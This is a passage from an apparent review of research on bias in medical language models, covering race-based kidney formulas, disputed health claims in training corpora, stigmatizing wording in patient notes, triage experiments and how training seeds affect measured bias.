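- **Pain threshold.** GPT-4 correctly denied any difference in all five runs. Some of Claude's answers gave a biological explanation for one, and Bard made unsupported claims about Black patients' cultural beliefs.
- **Brain size.** All four models correctly answered that there is no difference.

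A counterfactual test changes the patient's race in a prompt and compares the model's answers. It can miss bias in kidney function estimates, because a model that repeats the old race-based equation gives biased advice even when the user never mentions race.

The answers also varied between the five runs, and some debunked claims appeared in only some of them. If a model gives a race-based answer one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it, and five runs have a 33% chance. A clean result from one run is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

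Omiye and colleagues suspect that the models learned from outdated material on the internet and in textbooks, and that human feedback may have corrected their answers to some well-known sensitive questions. That would explain why the models answered questions about brain size well and questions about skin thickness badly. The experiment could not test either idea.

### Later models

The 2023 models are now obsolete, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the nine questions with models from 2025 or 2026. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up on kidney function, and it used models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers measured how much race changed the models' estimates, rather than asking for the formula. They generated 20,000 imaginary patients with random age, sex, creatinine and race (Black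 or White), asked each model for every patient's GFR, and fitted an equation of the same form as CKD-EPI's to the answers. Taking logarithms turns the equation's multiplied terms into a sum, so linear regression can recover the multiplier for race.

GPT-4's implied multiplier was 1.153, almost the same as the 1.159 in the 2009 equation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 1.227, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 1.008, which is almost no adjustment. GPT-4 and Claude also overestimated kidney function overall, with averages of 112 and 109 where the 2021 equation gives 93. A similar experiment on lung function also found that racial adjustments persisted.

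Han and colleagues ultimately attribute the problem to training data. Gemini's result suggests that a developer can avoid most of it for kidney function, but it doesn't show which stage of training is responsible.

Newer models have been tested with different questions, so the evidence does not show whether they still use the 2009 kidney equation. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5, Claude and Gemini received medical questions without the images they referred to. The models invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases, drawing on assumptions about the patient's demographic group. In the childhood obesity test, Wang and colleagues also asked seven models about a child's risk without specifying any group. None of the answers contained stigmatizing language, but even the best model mentioned a social cause, such as poor access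 to food, in only 39% of its answers. The same models tended to assign higher risk to Black and Hispanic children. Together, the obesity results suggest that newer models can avoid offensive wording and still treat race as a cause of disease.

### Disputed claims in three training corpora

In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched for false claims in three public corpora, Dolma, RedPajama and C4, and tested models trained on them.

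The study first tested clinical jargon, where the right answer is clear. It asked models the meaning of 100 abbreviations from hospital discharge notes and estimated how many corpus documents used each one in its medical sense. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) occurred 10,766 times in the notes but in only about 12 documents in Dolma, and every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong. On a second, older set of abbreviations, the correlation between a term's estimated frequency in a corpus and a model's accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.72. Larger models also learned more of the rare terms.

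The second part of the study covered 12 disputed or debunked medical claims. Jia and colleagues searched for documents containing both of a claim's key terms, such as "vaccines" and "autism", and took up to 100 with the terms within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o then classified each document as supporting the claim, opposing it or being unclear. The table gives results for eight of the claims. The percentages exclude unclear documents, and with samples this small they could easily be off by ten percentage points.

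| Claim | Supporting documents in Dolma (estimate) | Share supporting, Dolma | Share supporting, RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 46,000 | 31% | 25% |
| Ivermectin treats COVID-19 | 27,000 | 30% | 35% |
| Gerson therapy (a special diet) treats cancer | 7,200 | 52% | 57% |
| 5G networks cause COVID-19 | 7,000 | 13% | 4% |
| Fluoridated water causes cancer | 5,000 | 61% | 56% |
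| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 1,800 | 43% | 47% |
| Magnet therapy treats arthritis | 330 | 66% | 54% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 330 | 4% | 10% |

Most of the supporting documents in Dolma came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. Very few came from peer-reviewed research, clinicians' forums or medical encyclopedias.

The wording of the question strongly affected the models' answers. When Jia and colleagues asked four general models directly whether there was evidence for a claim, 85% of the answers denied it and 10% supported it. When the question took the claim for granted ("How does chelation therapy treat cancer?"), only 54% denied it and 31% supported it. Models with extra medical training did no better on direct questions, where 17% of their answers supported the claim. That rose to 27% when the question assumed the claim was true. Wording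 also mattered in a more recent test of five popular chatbots, in which half of the health answers were problematic and open-ended questions produced significantly more of the worst answers than expected (BMJ Future Health, 2026).

The link between the corpus and the models' behaviour was much weaker for disputed claims than for jargon. None of the three models with public corpora denied the claims about fluoride or magnets, which had the highest shares of supporting documents. Across all 12 claims, however, the correlation between that share and the models' support was only 0.28, and for the number of supporting documents it was −0.20. With so few claims, either could be due to chance. Still, it makes sense that the share would matter more than the number. Hardly anyone disputes what "AVSS" means, but a famous false claim attracts rebuttals, so it can have many supporting documents and even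 more opposing ones.

None of the 12 claims concerned race, so the study doesn't show how often these corpora repeat the race multiplier for kidney function. The multiplier also probably comes from different sources than those claims, because it spread through journals and official guidance, which a developer would normally consider the best medical text available.

### Possible remedies

Jia and colleagues call for better filtering of pretraining text. The simplest filter would drop the kinds of site that support disputed claims most often. This would remove a lot of bad advice about magnets and fluoride but have little effect on a formula from medical journals. The model would also lose some useful knowledge, because personal blogs supplied 36% of the sampled documents using "trach" for tracheotomy, and commercial health sites supplied 48% of those using "inh" for inhalation.

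A filter that searches for the claim itself has a worse problem, because it also catches documents that refute the claim. By the Dolma estimates, deleting every document that takes a position on a link between vaccines and autism would remove about 100,000 that reject the link along with the 46,000 that support it. The model would then have less evidence against the claim when a user raised it.

NIDDK's page of old equations shows how hard it can be to filter discredited formulas out of training data. The page opens by recommending the race-free equations, then prints the 2009 formula with its race multiplier for doctors who need to interpret old results. A filter that removed every document containing "1.159" would delete the page. If the page stays in the corpus, pretraining still rewards the model for predicting "1.159" before "if African American", even though the page advises against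 using the multiplier. Removing every trace of the formula would also be unwise, since transplant programmes needed it to work out how much waiting time their patients had lost.

Developers could instead give recent documents more weight. This suits the kidney equation, which has a clear date of replacement, but it would also reduce the weight of older medical text that is still correct. New web pages can also copy old formulas, so a document's date is a poor guide to the age of its claims. Some false claims are themselves recent. C4 has nothing on COVID-19 because its text predates the pandemic, while Dolma has an estimated 27,000 documents that support using ivermectin against it.

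Correcting a model in post-training avoids the need to sort the corpus. Han and colleagues suggest using human feedback aimed at specific biases. But developers must first know about each misconception, and raters must recognise it, which they may not, since some clinicians hold the same false beliefs. Developers should also test the correction with questions that assume the false claim is true, since a model that answers a direct question correctly may still fail these.

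Retrieval supplies current guidance without changing the model. When someone asks a question, the software searches a set of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Bard could search the internet in 2023 and still gave race-based answers about lung capacity, so web access alone is not enough. A search may also return NIDDK's page of old equations instead of its page of current ones. A hospital can reduce that risk by limiting the search to guidelines its own staff keep up to date. For eGFR, a simpler solution is to have ordinary software calculate the number with the 2021 equation and give the model the result.

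## Judgmental language in patient records

Journals and websites mostly describe diseases in general, but a patient's record describes one person in the words of the staff who treated them, so it contains opinions as well as findings. These opinions can affect a model when developers train it on records, or later when it reads a record to summarise a patient's history or suggest a treatment. There is much better evidence about the effect of reading a biased note than about the effect of training on one.

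### What record datasets contain and leave out

Hospitals restrict access to records to protect privacy, so researchers rely on a few public collections. One of the most widely used is MIMIC-III, which has about two million notes on more than 40,000 intensive care patients. The notes all come from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and date from 2001 to 2012. MIMIC-III's discharge summaries and caregivers' notes were the main medical training text for ClinicalBERT, according to *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026). In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) used 15,892 MIMIC-III records to predict deaths in hospital. Of the patients in those records, 81% were White, 83% spoke English and 58% had Medicare, the US government insurance mainly for people over 65.

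MedAlign is a much smaller collection, with the full records of 276 patients at Stanford's hospital. Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (*MEDALIGN*, 2023) built it to test models rather than train them, and compared its patients with the US population. The table adds each group's share of MIMIC-III notes, calculated from counts in *Echoes of Biases* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

| Group | US population | MedAlign patients | MIMIC-III notes |
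|---|---|---|---|
| White | 75.5% | 59.1% | 73.1% |
| Black | 13.6% | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| Asian | 6.3% | 16.3% | 2.4% |

White patients make up a smaller share of MedAlign than of the country's population, partly because 51 of its records give no race. Among the other 225 patients, 72% are White, which is close to the national figure, but 20% are Asian and only 6% are Black. Only one patient is American Indian, so the collection can't show how well a model serves that group.

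Each hospital also has its own writing habits. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) tested programs that detect biased wording. One, built on the clinical language model GatorTron, scored 0.95 out of 1 on obstetric and gynaecological notes like those it was trained on, but 0.68 on notes from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III.

Records also lack the results of tests that nobody ordered. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women with a certain symptom have heart disease, but doctors test 80% of the men and only 50% of the women. The records will show heart disease in 16% of the men and 10% of the women, and a model will learn that women have a lower risk. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) gives a similar example of training data from doctors who consistently underdiagnose women. Adding more records from the same doctors would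 reinforce the error rather than correct it.

Opinions are harder to spot in a record than missing tests. A doctor who calls a patient "non-compliant" or a "poor historian" (someone who gives an unclear account of their illness) is making a judgment, but it appears alongside measurements such as blood pressure. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that staff copy such terms from note to note, and that later readers treat the record as objective. As a result, one doctor's opinion can look like the view of the whole team.

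Liu and colleagues searched MIMIC-III for 33 stigmatizing words and phrases and found at least one in 21.5% of notes. The share was 24.2% for Black patients and 22.4% for White patients. The true rates are probably lower, because the list includes "compliant" and "adherent", which may be praise, and "compliance", which in intensive care can mean how easily a patient's lungs stretch.

### The same patient in two wordings

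In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University tested whether judgmental language changes a model's advice. They wrote a neutral note about an imaginary patient with each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia (widespread chronic pain that no blood test or scan can confirm). Clinicians often distrust or blame patients with these conditions.

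For each note, the team prepared 21 stigmatizing substitutions. Seven expressed doubt about what the patient said, seven blamed the patient, and seven maligned the patient's character. For example, the man in the neutral sickle cell note "still has 10/10 pain", while in the other version he "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" The pain score is the same, but the second wording suggests that the writer doesn't believe it.

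Each condition had 15 versions of its note. One was neutral, some contained 1, 4, 7, 14 or all 21 substitutions from the mixed set, and the rest contained 1, 4 or 7 substitutions of a single type. Huang and colleagues ran each version for 128 patients who differed in name, age, gender and race, for a total of 69,120 prompts across nine models. The sickle cell patients were all Black, so the team varied their sexual orientation instead of race. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Llama 4 and five from Chinese developers.

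Each model had to choose one of four treatments, which the researchers had scored in advance:

| Condition | 0 points | 50 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | Ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller | Morphine, 4 mg | Hydromorphone, 1 mg | Hydromorphone, 4 mg |
| Obesity with knee pain | Continue the current plan | MRI scan | Referral to a surgeon | Scan and referral |
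| Cirrhosis | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also admit to hospital to remove fluid | Also refer for transplant evaluation | All of these |
| Fibromyalgia | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also offer the drug pregabalin | Also complete forms for changes at work | All of these |

All nine models tended to choose less intensive care after reading stigmatizing notes. A single phrase produced a statistically significant change, and treatment scores fell further as the number of phrases rose. Expressions of doubt lowered the scores most. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia and smallest for sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues suggest that doubt matters so much in fibromyalgia because a model has little evidence except the patient's own account. Qwen and DeepSeek changed their answers most and GLM least.

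The wording affected the choice of treatment far more than the patient's name, age, gender or race did. Huang and colleagues measured this with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association with the chosen treatment) to 1 (the variable determines the choice). The comparison is somewhat uneven, because up to 21 hostile phrases change much more of a note than the word "Black" does. Still, a test that changed only race would have missed most of the bias in these models.

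The models also answered a ten-question survey of clinicians' attitudes, including how much they respect the patient. Their answers became more negative in every model and condition. Huang and colleagues conclude that the language degrades a model's underlying representation of the patient even when its treatment choice stays fair. The survey can't establish that, since the model may only be predicting how whoever wrote such a note would answer.

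The team then tested two remedies, using the most biased model for each condition. Having the model reason at length before answering reduced the bias but did not remove it. This helped much less with the most heavily stigmatizing notes, and hardly at all for Gemini on cirrhosis. Asking the model to rewrite the note in neutral language and then decide from that version worked less well than longer reasoning.

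Huang and colleagues take the failure of rewriting as a sign that models struggle to recognise stigmatizing language, but the model may instead have lacked information that the stigmatizing notes left out. In the neutral sickle cell note, the man missed an appointment because he had moved and had to wheel himself three blocks from the bus stop. The stigmatizing version mentions the move and the three blocks but doesn't give them as the reason he "no-showed". The model was instructed to add nothing when rewriting, so it could not restore the connection.

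Language models do seem able to recognize at least some kinds of judgmental language. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* describes a version of Llama 3 trained to find stigmatizing notes about addiction in MIMIC-III. It was 97.2% accurate on those notes and 97.9% accurate on notes from Wisconsin. A hospital could use such a detector to ask writers for a better description while they still remember the facts.

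### Emergency patients who later got worse

Huang's patients were imaginary, so nobody can check which treatment would have helped them. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), a team led by Philip Jarrett at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas used records of real emergency patients from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess whose later condition was known. The team paired patients who looked about equally sick on arrival, though only one of each pair later deteriorated, and asked three open models which patient should get priority. When the summaries were neutral, the models chose correctly well over half the time, giving priority to the patient who would deteriorate.

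The team then added one detail to that patient's summary and checked whether the model switched to the other patient. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that there were 18 kinds of detail and 221,556 comparisons. The results were:

- **Frequent emergency visits.** This detail moved patients down the queue in every model and at both hospitals. In the worst case, it turned the model away from the patient who later deteriorated in 9.4% of comparisons.
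- **Psychiatric emergencies.** A history of these had a similar effect, in up to 9.5% of comparisons.
- **Race, language and insurance.** None of these caused consistent harmful shifts.

These percentages are maximums, and the results varied widely between models. A shift counted as harmful only if it moved the sicker patient down. In the chest-pain experiment described earlier, teams of models rated a patient as more urgent when the prompt described him as Black, and a change in that direction would not count as harm here.

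Emergency staff have noticed the same problem among themselves. In *Experiences providing care to patients with mental health conditions*, a study at a Jerusalem hospital, one nurse compared psychiatric patients who visit often to the boy who cried wolf, saying staff push them aside until somebody discovers that this time they are seriously ill.

Jarrett's team also compared neutral and stigmatizing descriptions, and Alexander reports that the stigmatizing version did more damage every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But in both of UT Southwestern's examples, the two versions differ in content as well as tone. In one, the neutral "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" became "17 visits in the past 12 months", which adds information. In the other, the neutral patient was on maintenance treatment for opioid addiction, while the stigmatized one had injected heroin that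 day. That difference is relevant to triage, so the change in wording can't explain all of the added damage.

### When a judgmental word is also evidence

The main objection to these experiments is that words such as "noncompliant" contain useful information. If a drug isn't working, a doctor needs to know whether the patient has been taking it. The review *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* criticises the two automated studies it covered for not assessing clinical relevance.

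Huang and colleagues kept the vital signs and laboratory results identical, and their neutral notes do mention missed doses and refused treatments, but some other facts changed. The sickle cell patient "sometimes" needs extra oxycodone in the neutral note but "frequently" overuses it in the judgmental one. The patient with knee pain has a range of motion "limited by discomfort" in one version and makes a "poor effort" in the other, which changes the examination finding. A model that distinguishes between these descriptions is interpreting the notes correctly.

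The altered facts are unlikely to explain the whole effect. Most of those I expect to matter concern missed treatment and appointments, where the blaming phrases often leave out the patient's reasons.

 Phrases of doubt, such as "claims" and "insists", usually leave the facts alone, yet they lowered the treatment scores more than blame did.

A doctor's doubt can itself be evidence, because the doctor, unlike the model, has met the patient. But it is usually weak evidence. For example, if 10% of patients exaggerate their pain, and doctors write "claims" about 30% of those who do and 20% of those who don't, the word raises the probability of exaggeration from 10% to only 14%. If doctors are quicker to doubt Black patients who are telling the truth, the word is even weaker evidence in a Black patient's record, and a model that treats it as reliable evidence will treat Black patients worse even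 without using their race.

More intensive care isn't always better, either. When the second part of his note begins, the sickle cell patient is asleep but easily woken, and he isn't keeping his oxygen mask on. Opioids slow breathing, so a careful doctor might hesitate to give him the largest dose, which scores 100. The bottom of the scale, a non-opioid alone, is easier to defend because it would probably do little for a patient who already takes 200 mg of long-acting oxycodone a day and still has severe pain. The scores may be a poor measure of harm, but a consistent shift caused by tone alone is still bias, because the best treatment is the same for both notes wherever the facts are the same.

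The triage study measures harm better, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The researchers added each detail to the patient they knew would deteriorate, so any move down the queue was necessarily a mistake. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally sick, a model that gives them slightly lower priority could still be right on average. To check this, researchers would need to compare the size of the model's adjustment with the real difference in deterioration rates.

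A judgmental word can also contain useful information but move a model's prediction in the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues trained a model on MIMIC-III to predict which patients would die. One of their examples is a man who fell down some steps, lost consciousness and was "very combative" when he came round. The model put his risk of death at 48%, and he did die. When the researchers hid the word "combative", the estimate rose to 60%. Aggression after a blow to the head can be a symptom of brain injury, so the word should have raised the estimate. Deleting it improved this prediction, but replacing it with "agitated after regaining consciousness" would have removed the judgment and kept the warning sign.

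### Models trained on biased notes

Huang's and Jarrett's teams tested trained models, so they measured the effect of reading a biased note. A hospital can reduce that effect by correcting the note. But if a model has learned a bias from notes in its training data, it may give biased advice even about a patient whose note is neutral.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues looked for learned bias of this kind by comparing SciBERT, a small model trained on scientific papers, with a version whose pretraining they had continued on notes from MIMIC-III. They gave both models sentences such as "this is a 50 yo [GEND] with a hx of heroin addiction" and measured how much the medical context raised or lowered the probability of male and female words. SciBERT showed a significant gender difference in two of eight medical categories. The version trained on notes showed a significant difference in seven, all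 favouring male words.

Training on clinical notes from MIMIC-III changed SciBERT's gender associations, but the model didn't simply copy the proportions in the notes. Before this training, it had almost no preference between male and female words for hypertension. Afterwards, mentioning the condition more than doubled its odds of choosing a male word over a female one. Men made up 55.8% of the hypertension patients in MIMIC-III, but they were also about 56% of patients overall, so the model had exaggerated a pattern that was barely in its data. For mental illness, it leaned towards men even though most of those patients were women.

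The best-known example from the same study is about race. Zhang and colleagues gave SciBERT a sentence about a patient who became "belligerent and violent" and asked it to fill in where staff sent the patient. It chose a hospital when the patient was White and a prison when the patient was Black. SciBERT had not yet trained on the hospital notes in MIMIC-III, so it must have learned this association elsewhere, and cleaning up patient records would not have prevented it.

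Liu and colleagues tested the effect of stigmatizing language more directly by training their mortality model on MIMIC-III notes with and without the 33 words and phrases. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of real cases it finds). On notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care, the original model scored 2.97 points higher for White patients than for Black patients. Without the words and phrases, the gap was 0.05 points. Most of the change came from better predictions for Black patients, whose score rose from 61.1 to 63.7.

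On the full set of notes, the gap was only 0.69 points before the words were removed, so the striking result depends on the 24-hour subset. The published accuracy and recall for the full set also imply that, with the words removed, the model detected about 34% of the notes from patients who died, down from 46%. It predicted death less often, and its warnings were right about 49% of the time instead of 36%. This may be a bad tradeoff in intensive care, where a missed warning can be fatal.

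In a third project, researchers trained a generative model on 480,000 emergency records from Bordeaux University Hospital. Healthcare in Europe's *How AI can help detect and reduce bias in emergency medicine* reports that the model probably reproduced the staff's gender bias in triage. This is expected of a model trained to imitate their decisions, but without a comparison from before the training, the result doesn't show how much of the bias came from the records.

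These studies make it likely that models absorb bias from clinical notes, but the two that included a comparison used small models that predict missing words or deaths, not models that give medical advice. A direct test would train two copies of a current language model, one on the original notes and the other on the same notes rewritten in neutral language, and then ask both about patients whose records use neutral language. The rewritten notes would have to keep every clinical fact. Otherwise, a difference between the models could come from lost information rather than from the removal of bias.

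## Nine models trained to separate data from architecture

In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) trained nine models from scratch, one for each combination of three bodies of text and three architectures. They then tested whether a patient's ethnicity, age or sex changed which painkillers each model was likely to name. The results differed with both the text and the architecture, but the team tested only one model per combination, so chance may explain some of the differences.

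### Three architectures and three corpora

The three Transformer architectures were OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and two newer designs, Meta's Llama-3 and Mistral AI's Mistral. In this experiment, each had 12 layers, or successive rounds of computation, and each layer had 12 attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens matter.

Llama-3 and Mistral are more similar in design to each other than to GPT-2. To represent word order, GPT-2 learns a separate set of numbers for each position in a text, while Llama-3 and Mistral encode how far apart two tokens are. Llama-3 and Mistral also have gates in each layer that can strengthen or weaken parts of a token's representation, and they keep the numbers in a stable range with a simpler method than GPT-2's. The best-known difference between Llama-3 and Mistral is that Mistral's original design limits each layer to using the most recent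 4,096 tokens. The test cases were only a sentence or two long, so that limit could not have affected them directly.

One of the corpora, the Healthcare Comprehensive Commons Corpus (HC4), was medical. Maslenkova and colleagues assembled it from 35.7 million documents containing 89 billion tokens. Nearly all of it is scientific writing. Papers located through OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, supply 44% of the tokens, and full-text articles from the Semantic Scholar collection supply another 40%. Clinical guidelines make up about 0.03%. The corpus contains no hospital records, so models trained on it had little chance to learn from the judgmental notes described in the previous section.

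Several filters shaped HC4:

- **Language.** The team removed all text that was not in English.
- **Licence.** It kept only articles whose licence allows commercial use, which excludes most papers in subscription journals.
- **Subject.** Semantic Scholar articles without an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research, had to belong to a relevant field. The list of fields included physics and engineering as well as medicine.
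- **Length and duplication.** The team dropped records under 500 characters, abstracts of papers it had in full, and near-identical documents.

None of these filters checked whether a paper's claims were still current, so an article recommending the old race-based kidney equation could pass all of them.

The other two corpora, SlimPajama and FineWeb, are general collections made mostly of web pages. Maslenkova and colleagues cut both to 89 billion tokens so that every model saw the same amount of text. They also built a separate tokenizer for each corpus, each with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the corpus from the effect of the tokenizer.

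### From a pain case to a score

The test cases came from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The team selected questions about patients in pain, cut each one off after the sentence that mentioned the pain, and added "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed". For each of the 72 cases, GPT-4o then produced seven versions that gave the patient's ethnicity and a control version that left it out. Similar sets covered four age groups and two sexes.

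The models did not have to write anything. For each case, the researchers calculated how probable each drug's name was as the next words, and divided the probability in the version with the group by the probability in the control:

ratio = P(drug | case with group stated) / P(drug | same case without it)

If naming the group raises the probability of oxycodone from 0.0020 to 0.0024, the ratio is 1.2. A drug counts as raised if its median ratio over all the cases is above 1 and a statistical test finds the change consistent enough, and as lowered if the median is below 1 and the test finds the same. With nine opioids and seven ethnic groups there were 63 tests per model, so the team divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 63. The Net Bias Prescription Score is then:

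NBPS = drugs raised − drugs lowered

For example, for the GPT-2 model trained on HC4, stating that the patient was Asian raised five of the nine opioids and lowered two, with no clear change in the other two. This gives a score of 5 − 2 = +3 on a scale from −9 to +9.

The score counts drugs regardless of how much their likelihood changed. A drug that becomes 1% more likely in nearly every case adds one point, and so does a drug that becomes five times as likely. A score of zero can mean that nothing changed or that four drugs became more likely and four less likely, as happened for Hispanic patients with GPT-2 trained on SlimPajama. The cases stop before the diagnosis, so the score can't show whether a prescription would be appropriate. "Overprescription" here means only that a drug became more likely than in the control.

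### Differences by ethnicity, age and sex

The table gives the opioid scores for four of the seven ethnic groups, calculated from the published counts.

| Corpus | Architecture | American Indian or Alaska Native | Asian | Middle Eastern or North African | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC4 (medical) | GPT-2 | −3 | +3 | 0 | +4 |
| HC4 (medical) | Llama-3 | +9 | +4 | +9 | +3 |
| HC4 (medical) | Mistral | +6 | 0 | +5 | +1 |
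| SlimPajama | GPT-2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −7 |
| SlimPajama | Llama-3 | +6 | −5 | +2 | −3 |
| SlimPajama | Mistral | −5 | −4 | −2 | −1 |
| FineWeb | GPT-2 | −9 | −5 | −9 | −7 |
| FineWeb | Llama-3 | +8 | −5 | +3 | +6 |
| FineWeb | Mistral | −3 | −2 | −4 | −1 |

For Asian patients, the medical and general corpora had opposite effects. None of the models trained on HC4 had a negative score, and none of the others had a positive one. Architecture seems to matter more for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. After training on the same FineWeb text, GPT-2 lowered all nine opioids, while Llama-3 raised eight and lowered none.

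Across the whole table, training data and architecture have effects of similar size. The average score by training data is +3.4 for HC4, −1.8 for SlimPajama and −2.3 for FineWeb, a spread of 5.7 points. The average by architecture is +3.1 for Llama-3, −0.8 for Mistral and −2.9 for GPT-2, a spread of 6.0 points.

Differences between ethnic groups' scores are a better sign that a model treats one group worse than another than how far any one score is from zero. GPT-2 trained on FineWeb scored −8 for Black patients, which looks like severe undertreatment on its own, but it also scored −7 for White patients. It named opioids less readily for six of the seven ethnic groups, and only Hispanic patients had a positive score (+3). The pattern is less clear when groups are compared. With HC4, the scores for Black and White patients were +2 and +4 for GPT-2, +7 and +3 for Llama-3, and +1 for both with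 Mistral.

The clearest effect of the corpus was on age. For elderly patients, the three HC4 models scored −2, −4 and −2 on opioids, while the six general models scored between 0 and +5. For children, the HC4 models scored +5, +5 and +3, and no general model scored above +2. Elderly patients are more vulnerable to opioid side effects, which medical papers often discuss, so caution makes sense for them. But children also need caution, so the models didn't simply learn good practice from medical text.

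The results by sex were inconsistent. GPT-2 scored +9 for both women and men after training on SlimPajama, but −5 for women and −4 for men after training on FineWeb, although both corpora are general web text. Part of the reason may be the control prompts, which replaced "she" or "he" with "they" and "woman" or "man" with "person". "They were prescribed" is an unusual way to continue a case about one patient, so the comparison measures the effect of grammar as well as sex.

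Maslenkova and colleagues also tested the models on BOLD, a general bias test. Each model continues the opening of a Wikipedia sentence about a person, and a program rates the tone. The HC4 models' tone did not differ significantly from Wikipedia's for either men or women, and they tended to write more neutrally about ethnic groups. A developer who ran only this test might have chosen HC4 as the least biased corpus, but its models had the strongest tendency to bring up painkillers when a prompt stated the patient's ethnicity.

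### How much training runs differ by chance

Training begins with random values in the network and a random ordering of the text. Both depend on a number called the random seed, so two runs with different seeds produce different models even if everything else is the same. The bias scores in this experiment come from nine models, each trained once, for a single pass through its corpus. The statistical tests show that a particular model's behaviour is consistent over the 72 cases, but not that a second model trained in the same way with a different seed would behave like the first.

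The experiment therefore cannot distinguish an effect of architecture from an effect of the random start. Llama-3 and Mistral, for example, have very similar designs, yet on SlimPajama they scored +6 and −5 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. The cause could be a small difference in design, the difference in size (141 million parameters against 179 million) or chance.

Averaged over the four groups in the table, HC4 has the highest score with every architecture, and Llama-3 has the highest score on every corpus. Neither pattern is strong evidence, since each would have a one in nine chance of appearing if the scores were random. Llama-3's consistency is also hard to interpret because, if the researchers used the same seed throughout, all three Llama-3 models started from the same random numbers. The age results are more convincing. The HC4 models had the three lowest of the nine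 scores for elderly patients and the three highest for children. For any three given models, either result would occur by chance only once in 84 times. One such result among 13 groups could be luck, but two are less likely to be.

Other researchers have measured how much bias varies between training runs, though not in medicine. For *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models at five sizes, with nine new seeds each. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran two tests of stereotyping on the ten 410-million-parameter versions, including the original, in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. One test, CrowS-Pairs, pairs sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" with the same sentence using "diligent" instead of "lazy". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means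 no overall preference.

Yahia and colleagues ran the same test on 25 models that shared one architecture but had trained on different mixtures of text, so we can compare the effect of the seed with that of the corpus. The table shows the standard deviation (how far the models typically were from their average) in percentage points.

| CrowS-Pairs category | Across 10 seeds | Across 25 corpora |
|---|---|---|
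| Race | 2.25 | 2.28 |
| Gender | 1.31 | 2.76 |
| Physical appearance | 5.91 | 3.93 |
| All categories | 1.21 | 1.77 |

On gender, the choice of text made about twice as much difference as the random seed. On race, the models trained on 25 different corpora varied no more than ten models trained on the same one. The two sets aren't perfectly matched, since the models in the second had about a billion parameters. Still, the comparison suggests that a difference on race between two models is weak evidence about their training text.

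It also casts doubt on some of the smaller differences reported in the same study. For instance, Yahia and colleagues report that a model trained on a mixture of 75% one corpus and 25% another scored 63.5% on the second test, StereoSet, higher than models trained on either corpus alone (61.9% and 61.0%). Runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.84 points on that test, so a gap of 1.6 points between two single runs could easily be chance.

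Some of the variation between seeds may come from the tests themselves. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute the large spread in their gender measures to unreliable benchmarks rather than to real differences in bias. The physical appearance category, which varied most, has only 72 pairs. Seeds 3 and 4, which had the lowest overall CrowS-Pairs scores, are also the two that van der Wal and colleagues identified as outliers, with sudden jumps in error during training. The apparently low bias of these two seeds may partly reflect worse learning.

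But unreliable tests are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because studies that measure errors on practical tasks find similar variation. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) tested models that classify toxic comments. Across fine-tuning runs of one large model that differed only in seed, accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, while the gap in error rates between groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes six training runs of a speech recognition model that differed only in seed. For Black speakers, the group the model served worst, results varied 2.7 times as widely between runs as the margin of error from a single run would suggest.

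Maslenkova and colleagues report Llama-3's prediction error as an average of three runs. The error varied by less than 1%, but the bias scores could still vary much more. The researchers could address this by training each combination several times. Using three seeds for each would require 27 models, which is feasible at this size. They could then check whether models with different architectures differ more than models with the same architecture.

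### Evidence on tokenizers and size

The tokenizer could contribute to bias because it splits some groups' names and words into more pieces than other groups'. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register with 12 tokenizers. Only 4,052 were a single token in all 12. After they accounted for a name's frequency and length, the odds that at least one tokenizer kept it whole were 58% lower for names associated with Black people than for those associated with White people, 53% lower for Hispanic names, and 55% higher for names associated with Asian people.

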